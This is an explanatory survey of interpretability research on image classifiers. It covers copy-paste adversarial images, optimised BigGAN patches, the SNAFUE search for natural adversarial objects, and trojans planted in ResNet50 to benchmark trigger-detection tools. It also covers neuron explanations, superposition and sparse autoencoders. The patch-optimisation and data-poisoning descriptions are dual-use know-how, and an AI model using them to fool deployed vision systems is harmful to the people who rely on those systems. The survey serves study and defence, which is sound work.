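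### Captions for neurons and a pasted military vehicle

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in ordinary language instead of formulas, so its descriptions can include things like "long, thin objects". Its program, MILAN, starts with the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron responds. It then looks for a caption that fits these regions but would not fit just any neuron.

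To train MILAN, they collected captions for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people describing each neuron. A model trained on these captions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d to a set of image regions E. A second model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron. MILAN considers 50 likely captions and chooses the one with the highest value of

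log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific captions. Suppose the caption "objects" has a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.05 for neurons in general, while "animals and vehicles" has a probability of 0.015 for these regions and 0.0001 in general. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores about −3.3 and "animals and vehicles" about −2.4. MILAN therefore chooses "animals and vehicles", even though people would be slightly more likely to write "objects" for these regions.

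The caption given to a neuron can affect which explanation of a copy-paste image seems right. People who looked at the regions for one ResNet-152 neuron described them as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first description suggests a polysemantic neuron, the second an attribute-like feature, and the third a detector for a particular animal. Each would lead an experimenter to paste in different objects. Pasting in a snake-shaped piece of rope could help decide between the last two.

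MILAN also makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. It captioned one neuron "noodle dishes" even though the neuron's regions included brass instruments. A paste based on this caption could fail because the caption is wrong, even if the neuron strongly affects the labels. Hernandez and colleagues describe the captions as partial and potentially noisy. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, adds that MILAN needs a curated set of captions, which limits its use on tasks the set doesn't cover.

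To find neurons that might be easy to exploit, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to caption the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then measured how much the words in each caption differed in meaning. Removing the neurons with the most dissimilar words reduced the network's accuracy much less than removing random neurons did. They suspected that these neurons contribute to errors, and chose one that MILAN had connected with both animals and vehicles. Its weights indicate that it strongly influences the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep".

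Hernandez and colleagues took three ImageNet photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted in the main object from other photographs that did contain them. In one case, a military vehicle changed the label to "amphibian". ImageNet's full name for this class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and it contains vehicles that can travel on land and water, although Hernandez and colleagues call it an animal-related class unrelated to the pasted vehicle. The network therefore gave the pasted vehicle the name of a similar vehicle. This is close to pasting in an object from the target class, so it provides little evidence that the network confuses vehicles with animals. A military vehicle that changed the label to "hermit crab" would be much better evidence.

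The small number of photographs is another limit. Casper and colleagues, who later reproduced the earlier ImageNet examples with an automated search, note that Hernandez and colleagues developed each paste for a single source image. Such a paste may work only because the network already gave the two classes similar scores in that photograph, or because the object covers an important region. It can show that the predicted error is possible, but not how often it occurs.

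A small number of successes is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. Casper and colleagues describe all these hand-designed examples as proofs of concept that required human interpretation, trial and error. Suppose a paste has a 5% chance of producing the desired label for reasons unrelated to the explanation. After 20 independent attempts with different objects, photographs, sizes and positions, the chance of at least one success is 64%. The atlas test used 1,000 photographs per class, which reduces this problem for the choice of photograph but not for the choice of class pair or object.

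## Searching for pasted objects at scale

A program can search for objects to paste across thousands of class pairs and record which attempts fail, which hand-designed examples don't show. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues first optimised patches that a person could look at and describe. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell then replaced the person with a search through about 250,000 photographs.

### Optimising a patch that a person can describe

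Casper, Nadeau and colleagues attacked ResNet50 with patches from BigGAN, a network trained to generate realistic pictures of ImageNet's classes. BigGAN computes a picture in several stages, and they altered the output of one of the middle stages. The later stages turn that output into shapes, colours and surfaces, so changing it usually produces something a person can describe.

To optimise a patch, they repeated the same few steps. BigGAN generated the patch. A program varied its colours, sharpness, angle and perspective, then pasted it at random positions into different photographs, where it covered a sixteenth of the picture. ResNet50 classified the results, and gradient descent adjusted the numbers inside BigGAN to reduce a loss. For one pasted photograph, the loss is

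loss = −log p + R

where p is the probability that ResNet50 gives the target class, and R is a penalty that depends on how the patch looks. The program minimises the average loss over many photographs, variations and positions, so a patch that works in only one photograph or one corner scores badly.

The term −log p is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Reducing it makes the target class more probable. The penalty R has up to four parts:

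R = λ₁V + λ₂F + λ₃H − λ₄T

The constants λ₁ to λ₄ weight the parts. V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is larger for a speckled patch than for a smooth one. F comes from BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and is large when the patch looks artificial.

H and T come from a second classifier, which receives the patch alone. H is the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. It ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to about 6.9, when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. Reducing H therefore makes the patch look like some particular kind of object. T is −log q, where q is the second classifier's probability for the target class. It is 0.7 when q is 0.5 and 6.9 when q is 0.001. Because the formula subtracts T, the optimisation favours patches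 that don't look like the target. Without this term, the optimisation might get the label "fly" simply by generating a fly.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues call a patch "disguised" if the network doesn't assign it to the target class when it fills the whole image. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the network classified it as one, but it also had some of a pufferfish's colours and patterning. The researchers suspect that shrinking the patch blurs the crane's finer details and leaves the pufferfish features more prominent. How a network classifies a patch on its own therefore doesn't always show what the patch contributes at a small size.

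### From coloured balls to a traffic light

To design a copy-paste image, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues chose a source and a target class and optimised several patches on photographs of the source class. They then looked for a motif in the patches that resembled a real object, and pasted in photographs of that object. For these patches they used only V in the penalty, so the patches could look like the target class, and a person had to pick out the parts that didn't belong to that class.

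This is how coloured balls in the patches for bees led to the traffic light, which raised the network's confidence in "fly" to 97%. For Indian and African elephants, the patches suggested the colour blue, and pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could change its label to "African elephant". Neither species is blue, so the network may have learned a difference between their surroundings in the training photographs, though the experiment doesn't show this.

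Pasting in a photograph of a traffic light fools the classifier, even though the photograph is very unlikely to contain any faint pattern hidden in an optimised patch. This suggests that the visible motif matters.

The useful motif also depends on the source class. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared their patches with pictures optimised to maximise a single class's score. The pictures for "fly" had little that resembled a traffic light, and the pictures for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Someone who studied only the target class would probably have missed both objects. When they optimised patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches looked different from those that turned bees into flies, and they chose to paste a bee. They don't claim that these images are adversarial, since a bee already looks a lot like a fly.

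They limited themselves to ten natural photographs for each successful case, so the number of attempts is at least known and small. But they showed the six source photographs, out of 50, in which the paste raised the target's probability most. The rise to 97% shows how strong the effect of a traffic light can be, but it is weak evidence of the effect on a typical photograph of a bee.

### Ranking a quarter of a million photographs

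Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the choice of object with a method called Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image. They used the output of ResNet18's average-pooling layer, which contains the averaged detector responses from which the network computes its class scores, or logits. If two images have embeddings with the same proportions, their logits also have the same proportions before the biases are added.

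For each pair of classes, they optimised 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and kept the ten that worked best. They kept the term that discourages patches from resembling the target but dropped the terms that make patches look realistic, because real photographs would replace them. They then computed embeddings for the ten synthetic patches and for 265,457 natural pictures from ImageNet and three other collections. (The counts they give for each collection add up to 245,457, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) The natural pictures' embeddings can be reused for every pair of classes.

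Some of the activity in a synthetic patch is unrelated to the patch's effect, so the method gives more weight to detectors that respond consistently to all ten patches. A detector's weight is 1 − (standard deviation / mean) of its responses, or zero if that is negative. For example, a detector with a mean response of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a weight of zero.

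They also multiplied each synthetic patch's whole list by a number between zero and one that reflects the patch's success. As they define it, this step can hardly affect the ranking, because they ranked the natural pictures by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall scale of a list's values. The multiplication only removes the least successful patch, whose number is zero.

Next, they discarded every natural picture for which ResNet18 ranked the target among its ten most likely classes. From the rest, they took the 300 most similar to any of the synthetic patches. They pasted each one at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten that raised the target's probability most. This takes 15,000 pasted photographs for each pair of classes, whereas pasting every natural picture into the same 50 photographs would take more than 13 million.

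The pasted patches were 100 pixels wide and the photographs 256 pixels wide, so each patch covered about 15% of the picture. That is nearly two and a half times the area of the earlier BigGAN patches.

### How the success rate works

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell define a patch's success rate as the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share it assigned to that class before the patch was pasted. Suppose ResNet18 labels 2 of 50 whale photographs "great white shark" before the patch is pasted and 28 after. The success rate is (28 − 2)/50, or 52%.

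Subtracting the results for unpatched photographs corrects for photographs the network already gets wrong, but not for the effect of covering part of the picture. Random patches from the same collections would therefore be a better baseline.

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and the researchers screened the 300 candidates on all 50 of them. They appear to have used the same photographs to measure the success of the ten best patches. If so, the success rates are probably a little too high, because some patches make the top ten by luck. In a test on 100 random pairs of classes, success rose when they screened more candidates, but starting with four synthetic patches worked about as well as starting with 64, probably because most of the synthetic patches for a pair were alike.

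Random placement also averages over positions that may have very different effects, such as the whale's head and open water. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a much finer test, which moves ten optimised patches at three sizes across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, two pixels at a time. A 50-by-50-pixel patch has 7,744 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The same test with natural patches would show how much of their success comes from what they cover.

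### Similar classes and dissimilar classes

As a first test, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell searched for patches for all nine hand-designed ImageNet cases they knew of. Three came from the activation atlas, three from the work on neuron captions and three from the patches made with BigGAN. The search found successful patches in every case. In most cases, these had features similar to those people had chosen, but the search also found some new ones.

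This is better evidence than nine new examples would be, because the search had no access to the objects chosen earlier. The atlas cases came from InceptionV1 and the bee from ResNet50, while the search used ResNet18. The shared training photographs are therefore a more likely cause than a quirk of one network, as with the blue water and the grotto. However, the search started from pairs of classes that people had already found to be vulnerable, so its results don't show how common such pairs are.

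The researchers used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and paired it with five targets, the classes to which ResNet18 gave the highest average probability when classifying photographs of the source. This gave 5,000 pairs, with ten natural patches for each. In a separate test, they paired ten kinds of clothing with ten things found in traffic.

| Patches | Number tested | Success rate of at least 50% |
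|---|---|---|
| Natural patches, similar classes | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Best natural patch for each similar pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Pieces of target-class photographs | not stated | 10.4% |
| Natural patches, clothing to traffic | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

(The paper prints the second percentage as 19.5%, but 963 is 19.3% of 5,000.)

The successes are concentrated in relatively few pairs. About a fifth of the pairs have at least one successful patch among their ten, and those pairs average between three and four. If each natural patch had an independent 6.9% chance of success, about half of the pairs would have at least one. Success therefore depends heavily on the choice of classes. Some pairs may start with close scores. In others, the ten patches may share a feature that happens to work, since the search selects them for their similarity to the same synthetic patches.

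The success rate is much higher under the weakest standard, which requires only that one patch produce the target label in one photograph. All but one of the 5,000 pairs met it. But a single success is weak evidence that an object shares a feature with the target, because each pair offered 500 combinations of patch and photograph, and the researchers had picked classes that the network tends to confuse anyway.

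The clothing test came from a worry that vehicles might fail to detect pedestrians, since clothes usually appear on people. Synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs. Natural patches rarely did, but for 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one natural patch worked on at least one photograph. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell leave open whether ordinary objects contain too little evidence for the target or the search missed the ones that contain enough.

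Among the similar classes, many of the patches for a pair shared a feature that people could easily name. Patches showing young children changed the label from "tandem bicycle" to "tricycle", parallel lines pushed labels toward "spatula", and red and orange cars pushed them toward "fiddler crab". The children probably had this effect because young children often appear in photographs of tricycles. The lines and the red and orange colors look more like visual features that the network uses for the target class, but a person inferred these descriptions from ten pictures at a time.

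The researchers also tried to automate the descriptions by captioning each picture with BLIP, a captioning model, and asking ChatGPT to summarise each set of ten captions. This worked for the cats and the children, but ChatGPT described the black and white birds only as birds and found no common theme in the parallel lines. Captions tend to name objects, but the classifier may be responding to a pattern or colour. A white seagull and a black and white magpie are both birds, but only the magpie has the colouring of a killer whale.

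### Pasting in pieces of the target itself

Both groups also pasted in pictures of the target class as a baseline. The shrunken photographs that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used gave a mean target probability of only 0.0024, and pieces cut from the centre of such photographs did slightly worse, at 0.0018. With a mean of 0.0024, at most about one paste in 208 could have given the target a probability of 0.5 or more.

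Optimised patches worked far better than shrunken photographs, even when printed. The researchers printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The mean target probability was 0.312, 130 times the figure for shrunken photographs, though the researchers had selected these patches for their strength.

In the SNAFUE experiments, by contrast, 10.4% of the pieces cut from target-class photographs worked on at least half of the source photographs. Both results are plausible because the conditions differed in at least three ways that favoured the SNAFUE pieces.

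The patches in the SNAFUE control were larger, covering 15% of the picture instead of 6%. If a patch has to cover 10% of the positions before the target overtakes the source, only the larger patch would work. The classes were also easier to confuse, because the control used the same close pairs as the main test. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used random source photographs and random targets, so a typical paste had to turn something like a teapot into a truck.

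Screening probably made a large difference too. The SNAFUE control kept the best one in 30 pieces, just as the main search kept ten in 300. If none of the rejected pieces would have worked, the 10.4% success rate among kept pieces corresponds to 0.35% among all the pieces tried. Some rejected pieces may have worked, so the rate before screening could be well above that. Still, screening alone could raise a success rate near zero to about 10%. An experimenter could separate the three causes by shrinking the SNAFUE patches to a sixteenth of the picture, then repeating the test with random classes, and then without screening.

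The main result of 6.9% means that natural objects from other classes worked about two thirds as often as the pieces of the target itself used in the control. That seems remarkable if a classifier recognises a class by features that only its members have, but the comparison favours the natural objects. The search picked 300 of them from a quarter of a million by their similarity to successful synthetic patches before screening them, while the pieces of the target were not preselected. Some of those pieces may also have missed the object, because a crop from the centre of a photograph can contain mostly background.

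Pieces of target-class images can also serve as starting points for an optimised attack, as in *Copy and Paste* (Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, 2019).

### Five ways the search can fail

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell list five kinds of failure, which can overlap. The simplest is that the collection doesn't contain the right object. If no picture shows a red zip on pale cloth, the search can't show that the network responds to such a zip as it does to a shark's mouth.

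The search can also overlook an object that is in the collection. The researchers tested this on a network they had trained to give wrong labels in response to four particular pictures. They added these pictures to the candidates, but the search placed the right one among its final ten patches in only two of the four cases. An object's absence from the results is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it.

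Some successful patches resemble the target class. When the researchers tried to make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, the search returned photographs of African elephants. These had passed the filter because the network didn't rank "Indian elephant" among their ten most likely classes. A person would hardly find this combination of features unexpected, since the patch shows an elephant. Similar cases must account for some of the 3,451 successes, but counting them would require looking through the patches.

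In the last two kinds of failure, the search found patches that worked but didn't show why. For damselflies and dragonflies, the successful patches were too varied to suggest a common feature. For redbones and vizslas, two dog breeds, they shared too many features. Several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, any of which might have been responsible. To find out which, an experimenter would need to test them separately, for instance with a brown animal on a grey background and then with grass alone.

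### Networks with planted associations

A search for unknown errors is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the errors it should find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by planting 12 errors in a ResNet50. Each was a trojan, an association between a trigger in the image and a wrong label that the network learns from altered training data.

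Four of the trojans used small pasted pictures as triggers. For each one, the researchers pasted the picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed those photographs' labels. They blurred the edges of the pasted pictures so that the network wouldn't just learn to respond to sharp borders. After training, a smiley face pasted anywhere produced the label "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Two of the four trojans worked only on photographs of a particular class. For instance, a strawberry pasted into a photograph of a red wolf changed the network's label to "goose". To teach the network this combination, the researchers also pasted strawberries into photographs of other classes and left those labels unchanged.

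Another four trojans used objects already in the photographs. For one of these, the researchers relabelled some photographs with forks as "cicada", and the trained network then gave that label to 30.8% of test photographs with forks. The remaining four trojans applied a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, to the whole photograph.

They then tested nine tools that generate or search for pictures of what triggers a label, including SNAFUE and the BigGAN patches. For each trojan, people looked at ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people evaluated each tool, and another hundred evaluated the pictures from all nine tools together.

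No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half of the time. SNAFUE and two methods based on BigGAN patches were among the best. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that the highest score, 49%, came from all nine tools together. None of the tools could reliably reveal the style trojans.

Pictures of individual neurons inside the network helped less than pictures optimised directly for the target label. Casper, Li and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually affects a combination of neurons, and that neurons that support the target class often respond to other things too. This is a limitation of choosing objects to paste by examining neurons one at a time.

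The scores may overstate how well these tools help people find ordinary errors. Networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, and a multiple-choice question gives people a list of options that they wouldn't have in practice. People can also choose the correct option for a poor reason. One tool produced little more than noise, but the researchers suspect that the noise sometimes looked slightly more like the correct option than the others.

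The researchers also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a label. These methods had an easier task, because they were given photographs that already contained the trigger. Most were still little or no better at marking it than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers each part of the image in turn and measures how the label's score changes, consistently did better. It is also the closest of the 16 to a copy-paste test, since both replace part of a picture and observe the result.

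The 49% became the target for a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches. Between them, the methods used in the competition and the earlier study helped people find all the planted patches and objects, but the styles remained hard to find.

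The organisers had also planted four secret trojans with everyday objects as triggers. Five teams took part. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, they could use any method but had only one guess per trojan.

| Secret trigger | Label it produces | How often it works | Teams that found it | Guess of the team using SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 | spoon |
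| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 | barrel |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 | white dog |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 | boxing gloves |

The team that used SNAFUE scored lowest, with one correct answer, but two of its wrong answers were plausible. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so an ordinary network may well treat a barrel as evidence for "drum" and a boxing glove as evidence for "punching bag". If so, the search found real associations that the organisers had not planted. The competition measured how well people could tell a planted association from the others a network learns, which is harder than finding some object that changes a label.

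The two teams that found all four triggers could make this distinction. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the altered network and one without trojans. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, 2024) presents a method that estimates how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user types in, such as "carrot". The method can then rank concepts by how much more they matter to the altered network than to an unaltered one. Barrels would presumably count toward "drum" in both networks, so they would rank low. Someone examining an ordinary classifier usually has no clean copy to compare it with, so these scores probably overstate how well the methods would do there.

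Even without an attacker, networks often learn shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grass, that leave them with vulnerabilities similar to deliberately hidden trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report this in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a US government research programme to detect hidden trojans. They call these vulnerabilities "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them in the same way. Arguably the most successful detection method in the programme's competitions was trigger inversion, which starts from a wrong label and works backward to an input that produces it. Optimising a BigGAN patch for the label "fly" and then finding a traffic light is the same kind of search.

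## What the units inside the network respond to

When a pasted baseball produces the label "great white shark", the experimenter learns that the ball adds evidence for sharks, but not why. Researchers look for the reason in the detectors that both objects activate. A detector can link two objects in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions about what else will activate it.

### Three readings of a shared detector

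The detector may respond to a visual attribute that both objects share. A baseball's stitching and a shark's open mouth both contain a curved line of red and white, and a detector for such lines would respond to either. If so, it should also respond to the line alone on a grey background, and its response should fade gradually as the line gets straighter or its colours change. Painting over the stitching should remove most of the response to the ball.

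Alternatively, one unit may detect stitching and teeth separately, without detecting anything they have in common. An experimenter could test this by gradually blending a picture of stitching into a picture of teeth. A unit that detects a common attribute should respond throughout, but one that detects two unrelated things should respond at both ends and much less in the middle. In the second case, the weights leading into the unit should also fall into two groups, one for stitching and one for teeth.

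Pasting noodles onto a frying pan can make the network classify it as a wok, which suggests that the network
has learned that noodles and woks often appear together in photographs. A detector may respond only to noodles and still count toward "wok". If so, it should stay inactive when the network is shown an empty wok. A stronger test would be to retrain the network on photographs in which noodles appear equally often in woks and frying pans. The detector should then count much less toward "wok". This retraining wouldn't fix confusions caused by visual resemblance, such as that between stitching and teeth.

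Trying the same paste on other networks, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo, can help identify an unrelated pair, which is probably specific to one network. It can't show whether a pair shares an attribute or tends to appear together, since both kinds of pair should affect many networks.

### A census of 128 neurons

To estimate how often neurons respond to unrelated things, Mu and Andreas randomly sampled 128 neurons from their scene classifier and inspected each one's ten-concept formula by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) were polysemantic. They divided the 88 into three kinds, shown in the first three rows below.

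| Kind of neuron | Number | What its formula contains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction with related words | 50 | Concepts with a common theme, such as towers or bathrooms |
| Abstraction with unrelated words | 28 | Objects that look alike in some way, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| Specialisation | 10 | A narrower version of a marked concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
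| Polysemantic | 40 | At least some concepts with no evident relation |

The 28 abstractions with unrelated words matter most for copy-paste images. They include the neuron for vertical rails, whose formula looks like a random list because nobody had marked rails in the photographs. Someone who read the formulas without looking at the photographs might count all 28 neurons as polysemantic, which would raise the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

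Some of the 40 neurons judged polysemantic may also respond to a common property that Mu and Andreas didn't notice. But people can find something in common between almost any three pictures if they look for it. Researchers could check for this with a blind comparison, by showing people a mix of regions from several neurons and counting how often they still report a common property.

The census covers one layer of one network trained to recognise scenes, so we can't conclude that the detector behind the baseball has a 69% chance of being meaningful. The inference is even weaker because researchers choose odd-looking neurons for copy-paste images.

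Mu and Andreas also measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy was higher for neurons whose formulas fitted better, with a correlation of 0.31. We would expect this if unrelated pairs cause errors, but the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. A poor fit can also mean that the neuron detects something nobody marked, such as rails.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

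The formulas in the census describe only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) grouped a neuron's responses by strength and fitted a separate formula to each group. They found that changing the threshold changes the formulas, and their preliminary experiments indicated that the network uses several ranges of activity in its decisions. A small pasted baseball may produce only a moderate response, which the usual formula doesn't describe.

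La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can artificially raise the overlap score. They recommend using several measures together, including label masking, which, unlike the overlap score, involves changing the image. Label masking hides everything in a photograph except the regions the formula names, then compares the neuron's activity before and after. If a neuron described as "water AND NOT blue" responds much less when the surrounding rocks are hidden, the formula has left out something that affects the neuron's response.

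The beam search keeps only the best candidates at each step, so it can also miss the best formula, but testing every combination would have taken about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Suppose a neuron is active at exactly the 100 pixels of grass that aren't part of a football field. "Grass" also covers 300 pixels of football field, so it scores 100/400, or 0.25. "Tennis court" covers 50 of the active pixels and no others, so it scores 0.5. A search that kept only the best candidate would continue with "tennis court" and never try "grass AND NOT football field", which scores 1.

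La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present a method that avoids such mistakes by estimating the best score each partial formula could still reach and discarding those that can't lead to the best formula. They found that when concepts overlap, as grass and football fields do, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier searches were not the best available.

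Even the best formula for the rail detector would still be a list of objects, however.

### A car detector and where its output goes

Researchers can also follow the weights that connect one layer to the next. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Its inputs include wheel detectors and window detectors, with a separate weight for each position in the neuron's input area. A detector's activity excites the neuron where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Car windows at the top of the area and wheels at the bottom excite the neuron, so it should respond less when the wheels are above the windows.

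InceptionV1 treats dogs in a similar way. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later unit combines them. Units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side of the neck. As the essay points out, the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead. These circuits suggest that InceptionV1 takes some account of how an object's parts are arranged, but they don't check whether the object belongs in the scene.

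In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons instead of forming another pure car detector. These neurons mainly seem to detect other things, particularly dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. This saves neurons, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

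For example, suppose each feature activates two of four neurons, A, B, C and D. There are six possible pairs, so four neurons can store six features. Let a whale activate A and B, a baseball C and D, and a shark A and C, each with strength 1. If the shark score is A + C, a shark scores 2, while a whale or a baseball alone scores 1. A whale and a baseball together activate all four neurons, so the shark score is 2 with no shark in the image. After pooling, this can happen even if the whale and the baseball are in different parts of the photograph.

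This example is invented, but InceptionV1 does contain neurons that respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers optimise to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no property common to all three. This neuron is a clear case of the unrelated-pair reading, and it is in the same network that misclassified the whale as a shark.

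Showing that a neuron doesn't respond to two unrelated things takes much more work than finding one that does. *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. The researchers optimised images to activate the neurons, collected the photographs that activated them most, and drew artificial curves. They rotated the photographs to see whether the detector for the next orientation responded instead. They also read the incoming weights, checked which later units use the output, and rebuilt the detectors with weights set by hand. They still couldn't exclude a rare second stimulus, which a copy-paste image may exploit.

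### Splitting shared activity with sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Let x be the activity of the layer's neurons. The autoencoder computes a strength z for each entry in the new list and rebuilds x as

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

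where each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with few entries. Other versions simply keep the k largest strengths. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can then contribute to two separate entries, because cats and cars activate different sets of other neurons.

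*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. This revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed when looking at single neurons, and it split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features that extend over more than one layer, so an autoencoder trained on one layer may capture only part of a feature.

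The method could help show whether the stitching on the baseball and teeth share an attribute or are unrelated features that the network stores in the same neurons. If both activate the same entry, they probably share an attribute. If they activate different entries that draw on the same neurons, they are probably unrelated. But the result would depend on the length of the list. A short list might merge two unrelated features into one entry, while a long one might split a shared attribute into separate entries, such as red curves on balls and red curves in mouths.

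The results on trained classifiers are mixed. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of an aircraft classifier and found that several entries matched recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma then blurred parts of the images and suppressed selected entries to measure the effect on the class scores. Some entries were still polysemantic, and the method located features only coarsely. *SALVE* (2025) found entries specific to classes such as "church" and "English springer" in ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. An entry for churches as a whole would do little to explain why an object from another class adds evidence for "church".

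Naming the entries raises the same problem as naming neurons. Researchers usually look at the photographs that activate an entry most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail when the feature isn't confined to one part of the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers give the network a blank white image, artificially increase one entry's activation, and have a language model describe what the network then detects. For the entry that the baseball activates, the description might be of a ball, a mouth or just a red line.

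Researchers also score entries automatically. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the Monosemanticity Score as its main measure of interpretability. The score depends on how much the images that most strongly activate an entry resemble each other. An entry for vertical rails might score poorly, because cradles and fire escapes both have rails but don't look much alike overall. So a low score can't show that an entry stores an unrelated pair.

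### Superposition as a cause of adversarial errors

Several recent papers argue that superposition causes adversarial errors in general. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a strength aᵢ. Reading feature j from the layer's activity gives

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the amount that other features add to a feature's reading. If the directions for stitching and teeth have a dot product of 0.3, stitching with a strength of 5 adds 1.5 to the reading for teeth. A later unit with a bias of −2 would stay off at 1.5, but another 1 from some other feature in the whale photograph would raise the total to 2.5 and switch the unit on.

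In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models on data that varied in how often the features were present. Models trained on rarer features stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable to small perturbations. For one type of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

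They couldn't count the features in a real network, so they used an autoencoder's error as a substitute. Autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than that of a standard one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack on ResNet18 also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. (They list stages 256 to 2,048 units wide, though ResNet18's last stage has only 512, so there may be an error in the description of the network.)

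Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that they could not change it directly in a real network. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the evidence from small models and the evidence from ResNet18 rely on different proxies for superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the narrower claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability. They do not conclude that it is necessary. They built small classifiers in which each input number is evidence for one class, then forced the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the best possible attack from the class directions, and attacks found by gradient descent pointed in nearly the same direction, with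 cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. In one attack that turned "truck" into "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks on a ten-class dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the classifier with the two-dimensional layer was much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%.

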